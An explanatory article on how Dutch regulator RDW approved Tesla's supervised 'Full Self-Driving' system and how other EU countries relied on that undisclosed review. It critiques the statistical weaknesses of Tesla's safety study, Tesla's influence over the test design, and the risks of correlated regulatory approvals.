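Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is a driver-assistance system, not an ADS. A person must supervise it throughout, so an approval does not mean the car can drive itself safely. Its approval process in Europe is still useful evidence about how authorities make decisions, because many of them have had to judge the same product using one country's review.

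The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system in April 2026 and has since argued for its adoption across the European Union. Seven other EU countries had approved it nationally by October, according to *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in Claims Journal. Reuters found that other authorities were relying heavily on the Dutch research to decide how to vote on EU-wide approval.

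RDW has not published that research. Another Reuters investigation, *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026), reports that RDW would not say how it had evaluated the system or why it had found it safe. RDW said that releasing the details would violate Tesla's commercial secrets. Tesla had been pressing RDW to keep the documents confidential since late 2024. European experts on vehicle-safety law told the reporters that RDW was withholding far too much.

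Outsiders have examined some of the evidence that Tesla sent to authorities across Europe after the Dutch approval. Tesla claims that the system prevents fatal crashes, but all seven traffic-safety researchers who reviewed the European study for Reuters said it provides no evidence of this.

One reason is that cars using the system in the study had covered only tens or hundreds of thousands of miles. The table is based on a generous 500,000 miles and the American rates for human drivers that RAND used.

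| Outcome | Expected from human drivers in 500,000 miles | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 0.94 | 39% |
| Reported injury | 0.38 | 68% |
| Death | 0.005 | 99.5% |

Even a perfect record over this distance would provide almost no evidence about deaths. Tesla therefore compared behaviours that it treats as signs of crash risk, including honking, failing to indicate, sudden acceleration or braking, hard cornering and automatic emergency braking. The researchers said that hard braking can be a reasonable sign of danger, though its relation to crash rates isn't well established, and that honking and indicator use are poor signs.

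The study also compared Tesla's own professional drivers, who supervised the system, with ordinary owners driving by hand, so it could not separate the effect of the system from the effect of the driver. Suppose ordinary owners brake hard 10 times per 1,000 kilometres, and the professionals do so 4 times without the system and 5 times with it. Tesla's comparison would show that the system halves hard braking, even though it increases the professionals' hard braking by a quarter. These numbers are invented, but the comparison could not rule them out. Tesla could have avoided the problem by having the same professionals drive the same routes with the system off.

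Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions about its research. RDW said it had not relied on Tesla's statistics and had done its own extensive testing on closed tracks and public roads. If so, the flaws in Tesla's study don't undermine the Dutch approval. But RDW did not say how it measured performance or safety, so outsiders can't tell whether its tests were better designed.

Emails obtained by Reuters show that Tesla repeatedly tried to make the Dutch examination less intensive and pushed, with some success, to influence the methods and terms of the tests. Five experts on autonomous vehicle regulation questioned RDW's impartiality after reading the emails. RDW replied that it assesses all manufacturers' systems objectively and independently, and that contact with them is routine. An authority does need the company's help to understand a complicated system, but letting the company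 shape the tests is harder to defend, because the company knows best which tests its product would fail.

A weakness in the first review matters more when others depend on it. Suppose any one authority has a 10% chance of missing a serious fault. If eight authorities examine the system independently, the chance that all of them miss it is one in 100 million. If seven accept the first one's conclusion, the chance is still 10%, although eight approvals look much more convincing than one. The actual chance in this case is probably somewhere in between, because an authority can rely heavily on the Dutch work and still ask its own questions.

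Independent testers can also find specific faults without access to the confidential file. Belgium is among the countries that have approved the system. In September 2026, a Belgian safety group found that it often misreads speed limits, Claims Journal reports.

None of this shows that the system is unsafe, because a company can write a poor study of a good product, and a secret review may have been thorough. The European reporting also contains little about how RDW would examine a driverless taxi under R185. The taxi would have no human driver to catch mistakes, and the company would have to supply a full safety case.

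ETSC, a European road-safety organisation, says in its *Q&A* (2026) that EU governments could vote on the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, at a committee meeting on 15 December 2026. Before then, any of those governments could ask RDW how many tests it ran, what the criteria for passing were and how often the driver had to intervene. RDW could publish the same information without revealing how Tesla's software works.
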